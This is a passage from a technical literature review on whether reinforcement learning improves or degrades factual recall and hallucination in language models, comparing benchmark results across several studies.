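Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more probable relative to the bad one. The good answer was the reference answer, and the bad one was the most common wrong answer among 16 samples from the original model. For the bungee question, a pair might be "New Zealand" and "Australia". The pairs stayed the same throughout training.

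These are the results, in per cent of answers that the judge accepted:

| Model | Test | Before | SFT | RFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 63.5 | 62.4 | 65.2 | 64.4 | 69.9 |
| | Natural Questions | 30.2 | 29.5 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 46.4 |
| | PopQA | 23.5 | 29.5 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 31.4 |
| | SimpleQA | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | TriviaQA | 54.9 | 57.7 | 59.6 | 55.6 | 65.9 |
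| | Natural Questions | 22.8 | 25.4 | 25.3 | 23.1 | 36.9 |
| | PopQA | 21.1 | 25.7 | 25.9 | 21.3 | 27.5 |
| | SimpleQA | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 49.4 | 51.8 | 53.7 | 52.4 | 59.9 |
| | Natural Questions | 21.4 | 23.7 | 27.0 | 22.9 | 34.1 |
| | PopQA | 17.0 | 22.1 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 22.3 |
| | SimpleQA | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

RL had the best score in all nine cases outside SimpleQA. It added 10.1 points on average, compared with 4.3 for RFT, 2.7 for SFT and 1.0 for DPO. Yang and colleagues report only one run per setting, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs. But the choice of test questions could account for only about two points on Natural Questions, where the smallest gain was 12.7, and random variation in training is very unlikely to have produced large gains in all nine cases.

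The TriviaQA gains of 6.4 to 11.0 points are about as large as the 9.9 points that Ma and Hewitt got by training GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning. The models and scoring differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, if reinforcement learning mainly taught better reasoning, the gains would probably be much smaller when the models answered without reasoning.

The baselines failed in different ways. On Natural Questions, SFT quickly raised accuracy on the training questions while test accuracy hardly moved, so the models were mostly memorizing. DPO changed little in either training or test accuracy. This may be partly because its loss depends only on the gap between the good and bad answers, so it can fall when the bad answer becomes less likely, even if the good one doesn't become more likely. RFT's accuracy on Llama peaked early and then collapsed, although its 36.7% there is the best baseline result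 on Natural Questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that RL works better because it also learns from wrong answers, but Zhang and colleagues found hardly any difference between GRPO and RFT with regularly refreshed samples.

### The 27% average gain

Yang and colleagues summarize their results as an average gain of about 27%. This is a relative gain, meaning the increase divided by the starting score:

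relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

Llama rose from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, a gain of 16.2 percentage points, or 54% in relative terms. The 27% is also a relative gain, and a reader who takes it for percentage points will think the effect is almost three times as large as it was.

The average relative gain in the table is 27% only if SimpleQA is included, although the paper's introduction attributes this headline figure to three benchmarks. Without SimpleQA, the average over TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA is about 36%, so the headline figure understates the gain on the three tests where training worked.

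Relative gains are also a poor way to compare tests because they depend so much on the starting score. OLMo's score on SimpleQA rose from 3.56% to 4.33%, a relative gain of 22%, but this is about 17 more correct answers out of 2,192 and could easily be chance. On TriviaQA, the same model gave more than 1,100 additional correct answers, a relative gain of only 20%.

### Supervised fine-tuning on PopQA

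PopQA is the only test where RL had little advantage over supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a much simpler method. SFT raised PopQA scores by 5.3 points on average and RL by 6.5. Qwen scored 22.07% with SFT and 22.27% with RL, a difference of 17 questions out of 8,689. On Natural Questions, SFT's average gain was less than a tenth of RL's.

PopQA's design may explain this. Yang and colleagues split its template-based questions at random, so the test questions use the same templates as the training questions. A model trained on thousands of these questions can learn which type of answer fits each template and which answers are common. It could then guess a country or a film genre more accurately without recalling anything new about the subject. A model trained with RL could learn the same patterns, so some of RL's gain on PopQA may also come from better guessing. If that is right, gains on Natural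 Questions and TriviaQA are better evidence of improved recall, since their questions don't follow a small set of templates.

### Majority voting and reasoning prompts

Yang and colleagues tested whether sampling many answers and taking the most common one could make use of a model's occasional correct answers with less compute than training. With 32 samples from each untrained model, the gains were only marginal, and using 8, 16 or 64 samples made no real difference.

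Voting fails because it can only select the answer the model already gives most often. Suppose a model answers the bungee question with "Australia" 45% of the time and "New Zealand" 30% of the time. "Australia" will usually win a vote over 32 samples, and will almost always win with more. Training can change these percentages. If "New Zealand" rises to 50%, a single greedy answer is correct.

The other alternative was chain-of-thought prompting, in which an untrained model reasons step by step before answering. The prompt included instructions to recall relevant facts carefully and not to settle on an answer too early. This helped more than voting, but not for every model and test, and it remained well below RL in all nine cases. *Thinking to Recall* also finds that reasoning helps, and attributes the benefit partly to the extra computation that writing more text allows and partly to related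 facts that make the right one easier to produce.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to reasoning, because the model was trained to answer without it, using 400,000 sampled answers on the larger sets, but was only prompted to reason. Yang and colleagues did not train the same model on the same questions with and without a trace, which would be necessary to find out whether reasoning adds anything. Their results show that a large gain is possible without a trace, but not that training without one is the better choice.

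The choice of models also matters, because a model that has never learned to reason at length may gain little from being asked to. GPT-OSS-20B has learned to do so, and in Ma and Hewitt's experiment it scored 14.9 points higher on TriviaQA with its reasoning trace than without it. That is a larger gain than RL produced on TriviaQA for any model here.

### Other algorithms, tests and model sizes

To see whether the gain depended on GRPO, Yang and colleagues repeated the Natural Questions runs with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and checks whether each answer did better or worse than predicted, whereas GRPO compares the answer with others to the same question. PPO's final scores were 46.4% for Llama, 37.1% for OLMo and 32.5% for Qwen, close to GRPO's 46.4%, 36.9% and 34.1%. Qwen's 1.6-point difference is small enough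 to be due to chance.

They also tested each trained model on the other datasets. Models trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions or PopQA generally improved on the other two, with a few exceptions among the Llama and OLMo runs. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that the models had only learned the quirks of one dataset. It can't rule out a change in general answering habits, because the answers in all of these datasets are short names, dates or places, and a model that learns to give such answers will score higher on all of them.

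Larger models gained about as much as small ones. These are the scores on Natural Questions, in per cent:

| Model | Before | After RL | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 34.1 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25.2 | 41.9 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.9 | 42.1 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.6 | 49.6 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31.4 | 43.6 | 12.2 |

(The last model is a mixture of experts, which uses only about a tenth of its parameters for any one token.)

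The gain did not shrink with model size, at least up to 72 billion parameters, as it might have if larger models already recalled most of what they store. The 72-billion-parameter model still failed on about half the questions after training, so further gains were possible.

The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored almost as high as the untrained one with ten times as many parameters. Either small models leave many stored facts unused, or part of the gain comes from something other than knowledge, such as learning which form of answer matches the Natural Questions key. In the largest run, the judge was also grading a trained copy of itself. The team compared the judge's grades with those of human graders and found no wrong answers that it had accepted, but the sample came from two of the three smaller models.

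### The failure on SimpleQA

None of the four methods helped on SimpleQA. After RL, Llama had about 15 fewer correct answers than before, Qwen had 6 fewer and OLMo had 17 more, out of 2,192. Changes this small are well within the range expected from chance.

Yang and colleagues blame scarce rewards, because on SimpleQA most groups of sampled answers are entirely wrong and give GRPO no training signal. If a model's sampled answers are right 4% of the time, at most 5 × 4% = 20% of its groups of five can contain a correct one. The true share will be lower, because correct answers tend to come from the same few easy questions. In the first pass over 2,000 training questions, fewer than 400 would therefore affect the model.

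Experiments on other tasks show that this can be a serious obstacle. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) describes training a small model on mathematics problems with images. The problems were chosen so that only 3.6% of the model's sampled answers were correct, the same as OLMo's starting score on SimpleQA. At the start of GRPO training, between 85% and 97% of the groups of four sampled answers contained no correct answer. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models had to find the shortest path through a maze described in text. GRPO did not reliably improve models that rarely succeeded at the start. For models with a somewhat higher starting success rate, the outcome depended on the random seed, and models with even higher starting rates learned well.

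When Yang and colleagues replaced the judge with exact match, which accepts far fewer answers, most of the gain on Natural Questions disappeared. They conclude that this kind of training needs a dataset on which the model already has some success.

However, scarce rewards can't be the whole explanation. A model trained on Natural Questions gets plenty of rewards, and it improves on TriviaQA and PopQA without having trained on them. SimpleQA was the one consistent exception to this transfer in all three models. If its facts were stored in the models and merely hard to produce, some improvement should have shown up there too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that SimpleQA may exceed the knowledge of models this size. Ma and Hewitt also found no significant Ex-Recall gain on SimpleQA after training a 20-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA.

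The account is also hard to reconcile with the finding that, on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the most useful training questions were those the model had failed in all 128 samples, since rewards should be scarce for those questions too. Perhaps the model had stored some of their answers and eventually produced them, but lacked most of SimpleQA's. SimpleQA also had only a fifth as many training questions. Training a much larger model on SimpleQA would help separate these explanations, since such a model would have stored more of the answers, but Yang and colleagues ran their larger models only on Natural Questions.

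### A rerun by another team

In August 2026, Ying and colleagues included the method, under the name "Unlock", among the baselines for their own two-stage training. They again used GRPO and a 72-billion-parameter judge for the reward. But they trained on HotpotQA and, as with their own method, put retrieved facts in the prompt. GPT-4o graded the test answers. The scores on three tests that the models had not trained on, in per cent, were:

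| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
| Direct answer, no training | 28.7 | 51.6 | 18.0 |
| Direct answer, after "Unlock" | 28.5 | 52.0 | 18.3 |
| Reasoning, no training | 28.3 | 51.2 | 17.8 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | |
| Direct answer, no training | 30.8 | 50.9 | 19.6 |
| Direct answer, after "Unlock" | 32.0 | 51.9 | 20.3 |
| Reasoning, no training | 33.8 | 60.1 | 22.3 |

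Qwen2.5-7B barely improved, although in the original study it had gained between 5 and 13 points on every benchmark except SimpleQA. Even on HotpotQA itself, its score rose only from 32.7% to 35.3%.

The result is disappointing for the method, but the rerun is not a proper replication. HotpotQA questions usually need two facts, and a model that has to answer immediately may seldom get them right, which leaves fewer correct answers to reinforce. The starting score on Natural Questions was also higher than the 21.4% the same model had in the original study, because of either the retrieved facts or the different judge. Ying and colleagues trained their own models in a single pass over about 14,000 questions, while Yang and colleagues made eight passes over 10,000. If the baseline followed the single-pass schedule, it had much less training than in the original study. The rerun suggests that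 the large transfer gains depend on the training questions or the amount of training, and that a binary reward alone does not guarantee them.

The results for Qwen3-8B, which can reason before answering without a special prompt, also qualify the claim that RL improves recall more than reasoning does. Reasoning raised the model's TriviaQA score by 9.2 points without RL, while RL training to answer directly raised it by 1.0.

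## The view that reinforcement learning makes models less reliable on facts

Developers train reasoning models mainly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. On a third view, this training makes models less reliable about facts. Changing a model's weights to improve its mathematics could disturb facts stored in the same weights. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so false statements in the reasoning trace do not reduce it if the answer is right, and a longer trace can contain more of them. A wrong answer also scores no lower than "I don't know", so a model never gains reward by declining a question.

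A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, but researchers measure it in different ways. Some count only wrong answers, while others count every response that isn't a right answer, including refusals and answers that break off. A model that declines fewer questions can give more right answers and more wrong ones, which would raise its hallucination rate by the first measure and lower it by the second.

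### OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's own figures. In April 2025 the company released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that followed its earlier o1. All three learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. In the system card, a safety report that accompanied the release, OpenAI (2025) gave results on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, its own set of questions about people. These are the figures in per cent:

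| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 47 | 49 | 20 |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 44 | 51 | 79 |
| PersonQA, accuracy | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 16 | 33 | 48 |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 but also gave more right answers. The card does not define the hallucination rate exactly. If it is the share of all questions answered wrongly, o1 declined about 37% of the questions and o3 8%. On that reading, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions than o1, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 64%, compared with 75% for o1.

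OpenAI similarly explains that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. The company added that it needed more research to understand the cause. The figures are therefore good evidence that o3 was worse than o1 at holding back when it didn't know, but not that it had lost knowledge, since its accuracy was higher on both tests.

OpenAI attributes o4-mini's poor PersonQA results to its size, because smaller models know less. That explains the low accuracy, but not why o4-mini declined to answer only about 1% of SimpleQA questions even though it got four in five wrong.

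It is also unclear how much of this was due to reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not publish how o3's training differed from o1's, and the models may differ in many other ways. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines.

### DeepSeek-R1 at each stage of training

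*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports test scores for the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, at several points in training. It also compares the finished model with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same pre-trained base. R1 did better on SimpleQA (30.1% against 24.9%) but worse on Chinese SimpleQA, a similar test with Chinese questions (63.7% against 68.0%).

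The team first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. It practised on mathematics, programming and logic problems and produced more than five million sampled answers. R1 itself went through four stages:

1. SFT taught the base model to reason from a few thousand examples (Dev1).
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems followed (Dev2).
3. The team went back to the base model and ran SFT on a larger mix of reasoning and other text (Dev3).
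4. A last round of reinforcement learning combined reasoning problems with rewards for helpfulness and safety (R1).

| Version | Latest training | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 30.3 | 66.4 |
| Dev1 | SFT | 17.8 | 58.8 |
| Dev2 | RL, starting from Dev1 | 28.2 | 64.2 |
| Dev3 | SFT | 24.9 | 66.9 |
| R1 | RL, starting from Dev3 | 30.1 | 63.7 |

Both rounds of reinforcement learning raised the SimpleQA score, by 10.4 and 5.2 points. On Chinese SimpleQA, reinforcement learning raised the score by 5.4 points in the second stage but lowered it by 3.2 in the last. DeepSeek originally attributed the model's lower Chinese score than V3's to safety training, after which the model refused to answer some questions. This is consistent with the drop in the last stage, the only one that used safety rewards. But Dev3, which had not had safety training, already scored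 slightly below V3, so refusals may not explain the whole gap.

These scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code erases factual knowledge. But part of the 10.4-point gain may be a recovery, because the small SFT stage before it seems to have hurt the model's performance. Guo and colleagues report only the share of correct answers, so R1 could also have given more wrong answers than V3, as o3 did compared with o1.

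### Li and Ng's three hallucination tests

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) make the most direct case that reinforcement learning increases hallucination. They compared six ordinary models with six reasoning models on three tests and found that the reasoning models hallucinated much more.

None of the tests measures closed-book recall in the strict sense. TruthfulQA contains questions that can lead a model to repeat a popular misconception. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 judges whether each answer is truthful, and an evasive answer can pass. HalluQA is a similar test in Chinese, with GPT-4 as the judge. In the part of HaluEval that Li and Ng used, the model is given a question with two possible answers and picks one, so it only needs to recognize the correct fact.

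These are some of their results, in per cent of truthful or correct answers:

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| OpenAI o1 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

R1 did worse than V3 on all three tests, by 8 to 19 points. However, four of the six reasoning models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had no reinforcement learning of their own. DeepSeek made them by distillation, meaning supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces from a stronger model. Their poor results may be due more to imitation than to reinforcement learning.

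The HaluEval scores are also suspicious. Random guessing between the two answers would score about 50%, so ignorance alone can't explain why the distilled model scored 11.6% and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that unlike the distilled model was trained with reinforcement learning, scored 29.6%. The scoring program may have counted long traces without a readable final answer as errors. And OpenAI's o1, which was not in any of the six pairs, beat the company's ordinary model GPT-4o on every test.

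Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval answers where V3 was right and R1 wrong. Most of the errors came from a false step in the reasoning, as with the Curious perfume, where R1 started from the wrong singer. A reasoning trace can therefore cause errors, but this sample can't show whether reasoning causes more errors than it prevents, because it left out every question where reasoning had kept R1 from making a mistake.

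### The theoretical argument

Li and Ng also offer a mathematical explanation. They analyse a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a correct answer moves the weights by some amount g and a wrong answer leaves them unchanged. If the model is right with probability p, the average movement is p × g and the standard deviation is g × √(p(1 − p)). The noise relative to the average is therefore

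standard deviation / average = √((1 − p) / p)

For p = 0.5 this is 1, and for p = 0.04 it is about 4.9. When correct answers are rare, most samples change nothing and a few cause a sudden jump, so training is unstable. (Li and Ng state that the variance itself becomes extremely high for small p, but p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as p does. Only the relative noise grows.)

Their next point concerns entropy, a measure of how varied a model's answers are:

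H = −Σ π(y) × log π(y)

where π(y) is the probability of answer y and the sum runs over all possible answers. To find rare correct answers, the model must keep trying different ones, so its entropy must stay high. Li and Ng argue that this makes false statements more likely. Finally, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so nothing in training pushes it to change.

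The points about noise and fixed wrong answers explain why reinforcement learning may fail to correct a mistake, but not why a model would make more mistakes after training than before. The entropy argument could explain this, but Li and Ng assume that the model keeps exploring, and in practice it often explores less. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several studies in which reinforcement learning lowered entropy. GRPO also differs from the simple form in the proof, because it makes wrong answers less likely whenever the group contains a better one.

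### A reward for each reasoning step

The remedy that Li and Ng propose is easier to defend than the theory. Their method, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), checks the trace as well as the answer. Each factual training question comes with passages from Wikipedia. A second model compares every sentence of the trace with the passages and gives it a score s of 1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. For a trace of N sentences,

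reward = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Ordinary GRPO turns the reward into one advantage and applies it to the whole answer. FSPO reverses the advantage's sign for a sentence when it doesn't match the sentence's accuracy. If an answer is better than average for its group but its reasoning trace contains a false statement, training makes that statement less likely and the rest more likely. In the perfume example, a sentence that correctly named Britney Spears would become more likely even if the model then got the birthplace wrong.

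Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 multi-hop questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the models' scores before and after training, in per cent. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
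| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

The gains are large, but they are measured against untrained models, so they combine the effect of checking sentences with the effects of the rest of the training. Li and Ng also ran plain GRPO on the same data, starting from the Qwen base model, and FSPO scored higher on HaluEval and MATH-500 throughout. They report this comparison for only one model and one of the three hallucination tests. Still, four-fifths of the training problems were mathematics, and the models became more truthful on the same tests that Li and Ng used to show the harm, so reinforcement learning on mathematics does not inevitably cause that harm.

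### Reasoning models sorted by type of training

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) evaluated public reasoning models on real closed-book tests, SimpleQA and TriviaQA, with an LLM judging the answers. They grouped the models by how the developers had trained them, and compared each with an ordinary model as close as possible to its starting point. The table gives each pair's accuracy in per cent, with the ordinary model first.

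| Reasoning model | Compared with | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SFT, then RL** | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Same model, reasoning off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B base | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| **RL only** | | | |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B base | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
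| DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| **Distillation only** | | | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
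| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B base | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning improved on both tests, while every model trained with only one of them lost accuracy on at least one test. Yao and colleagues conclude that SFT followed by reinforcement learning reduces hallucination, and that either one alone increases it.

The word "hallucination" is misleading here, since the team counted every answer that the judge didn't accept. Some of the failures were not false claims at all. Asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated an invented quotation until it ran out of space and never gave an answer. Yao and colleagues found such repeated flawed reasoning in 17.8% of its failures on SimpleQA, compared with 5.6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. In another 4.6% the final answer contradicted the trace, compared with 1.0%.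 A distilled model made the same kind of error when asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers. Its trace settled on Freddie Keppard, which matched the answer key, and it then answered "Fred Hager". (The key was wrong too: the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

DeepMath-Zero's weights also changed very little in training, on average about a fortieth as much as those of Qwen3-14B. Such a small change seems unlikely to have erased the answers to a fifth of the TriviaQA questions. More likely, the training disrupted the way the model gives answers.

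R1-Zero fits poorly with the claim about reinforcement learning alone. It had no SFT, yet it scored as well on SimpleQA as the finished R1 and better than V3. Yao and colleagues did not test R1-Zero, which is much larger than the three models in their RL-only group, so the harm may depend on model size or on how well the training went rather than on the missing SFT stage.

Some of the comparisons do not measure the effect of training. Qwen3-32B had the same weights in both conditions, so its gain shows only that reasoning helps when answering. The gains in this group are also small. GLM-4-Z1-32B gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA, which is about 26 questions. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed only finished models, and that a stricter study would control the data, the length of training and the settings.

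They also looked at calibration, in this case whether a model gives the same answer consistently only when that answer is likely to be right. They asked each question ten times and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

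A perfectly calibrated model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both kinds of training. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for the distilled Qwen3-14B. These findings fit the accuracy results but cover only a few models.

In a further experiment, Yao and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be right, and report that it worked worse for models with only one kind of training. This result is less convincing because nine of the ten accuracies listed for the classifier are identical, to the decimal place, to the models' own TriviaQA scores. This is probably a mistake in the table, and the figures can't support any conclusion about what the models represent internally.

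### The same pair of models on different tests

Zhang and colleagues reject the view that reinforcement learning improves reasoning but weakens factual recall. Their evidence includes the eight pairs of public models. The reasoning version scored higher on PopQA in seven pairs, by up to 13.4 points, and about the same in the DeepSeek-V3.1 pair.

Several teams have tested V3 and R1, so it is possible to line up their results for this one pair:

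| Test | V3 | R1 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.1 | Guo and colleagues |
| SimpleQA | 23.8 | 28.5 | Yao and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | 76.8 | 79.0 | Yao and colleagues |
| PopQA | 43.0 | 51.3 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 68.0 | 63.7 | Guo and colleagues |
| TruthfulQA | 53.0 | 45.2 | Li and Ng |
| HalluQA | 59.1 | 51.1 | Li and Ng |
| HaluEval | 70.6 | 51.8 | Li and Ng |

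Hu and colleagues say researchers still disagree about whether models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning hallucinate more, citing Yao and colleagues on one side and Li and Ng on the other. For R1, at least, much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. R1 did better on every closed-book test in English but worse on the tests of misconceptions and of choosing between two answers. A model could recall more facts and still reason its way to a common misconception.

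However, no such pair can isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The two versions may also differ in other parts of their training, and the reasoning version writes a trace before it answers, while the ordinary version is prompted to give only the answer. The gap therefore combines the effects of training with the benefit of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a single model with a reasoning mode that users can switch on, so its near-zero difference means only that a trace didn't help on PopQA. On medical billing codes, the same model gained 26.8 points from reasoning.

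Reasoning can also make easy recall less accurate. Zhang and colleagues gave V3 and R1 pairs of patent codes and asked for the nearest category that contains both. They scored each model's recall of the chain of categories, with 1 as a perfect score. When the chain had two links, V3 scored 0.865 and R1 scored 0.725. R1 moved ahead at four links and led by 0.107 at six. There were only 20 questions at each length, so the exact figures are uncertain.

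Their results for distilled models agree with those of Yao and colleagues. On the medical codes, a version of Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 scored 37.5%, about the same as the ordinary version (37.9%) and well below the reasoning version (48.2%). This is another reason not to count distilled models as evidence about reinforcement learning.

### Accuracy and wrong answers in newer models

Reasoning models released after o3 have become more accurate on factual questions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Both are reasoning models, so a model can be trained heavily in reasoning and still recall facts well. However, the improvement could have come from a larger model or better pre-training data, and accuracy alone does not measure how often the models gave a wrong answer when they could have declined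 to answer.

Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a listing of results for models without web access, gives both rates for several OpenAI models. The last column is what remains after subtracting both rates from 100%, and should be roughly the share of questions that the model declined:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 4 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
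| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 46 | 47 | 7 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning | 22 | 26 | 52 |

The small reasoning version of GPT-5 was right about as often as o4-mini but wrong only about a third as often, because it declined to answer half the questions. The full reasoning version gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the version without reasoning. Training a model to reason therefore does not have to lead to a high rate of wrong answers.

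Models from different companies vary even more in how often they decline. When the research group Epoch AI ran SimpleQA Verified, the test by Haas and colleagues, with no added instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch began telling models not to abstain and withdrew the scores it had measured without that instruction. The new scores are a fairer comparison of what the models can recall, but they no longer show how the models behave when free to decline.

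Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports accuracy and hallucination separately in its AA-Omniscience test and also combines them in an index that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and treats refusals as neutral. In results from around March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same accuracy, 56% and 55%, but their index scores were 16 and 33. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on about 40% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on about 22%. The newer model scored higher because it declined to answer more often when it would have been wrong. The lowest hallucination rate was 0%, for the reasoning versions of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but that figure is hard to interpret by itself because a model that declined every question would also score 0%.

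Two benchmarks disagree on whether reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary ones. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models at the limits of their knowledge, reports higher hallucination rates for reasoning models. Longer reasoning did not increase hallucination, and GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. *HalluWorld* (2026) reports the reverse for questions about a simulated computer terminal, where reasoning models hallucinated in 5.9% to 21.0% of cases and ordinary models in 26.3% to 56.5%. That test requires models to keep track of a situation rather than recall stored facts, so reasoning has an obvious advantage.

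Even in *HalluWorld*, reasoning was less dependable on questions where the right response was to admit uncertainty. GPT-5.5 did worse on these questions at three of its four reasoning settings than with reasoning off, but it did best at the remaining one.

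## How much of the gain is knowledge and how much is answer wording

The evidence that reinforcement learning improves recall is higher test scores, which can rise because a model answers more questions correctly or because it words the same answers in a way that the scoring program accepts. Ma and Hewitt scored each answer by both exact match (EM) and Ex-Recall, which also accepts longer answers, so their results can be used to roughly separate the two effects.

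### Splitting the exact-match gain

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, use a simple identity to compare a strict measure with a lenient one. If the gap is the lenient score minus the strict score, then

strict gain = (gap before training − gap after training) + lenient gain

For GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, the gap between Ex-Recall and EM shrank from 23.6 points to 6.4. Of the 27.1 points that the model gained in EM, 17.2 therefore came from the smaller gap and 9.9 from the higher Ex-Recall. The same calculation for the other tests gives:

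| Test | EM gain | From the smaller gap | From higher Ex-Recall | EM ÷ Ex-Recall, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.1 | 17.2 | 9.9 | 61% → 91% |
| Natural Questions | 12.2 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 20% → 52% |
| HotpotQA | 9.5 | 7.4 | 2.1 | 29% → 62% |
| SimpleQA | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 51% → 80% |

By this count, wording accounts for 60% to 78% of the EM gain, depending on the test. The last column roughly measures how often the model stated a recalled answer in exact form, since nearly every exact match also counts under Ex-Recall. If that share had stayed at 61% on TriviaQA, the rise in Ex-Recall would have added only about 6 points to EM.

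The half-credit rule encourages this change because the model can double its reward on a question by trimming a correct sentence to the reference answer. On the TriviaQA test set, the average reward would have been about 0.48 before training and 0.67 after, ignoring the small format penalty. Nearly half of that increase comes from trimming answers that already contained the reference.

The prompt also told the original model to put its final answer between two tags, but did not tell it to give only a name or date. The model's low exact match (EM) score on Natural Questions, 6.0%, is partly due to this missing instruction.

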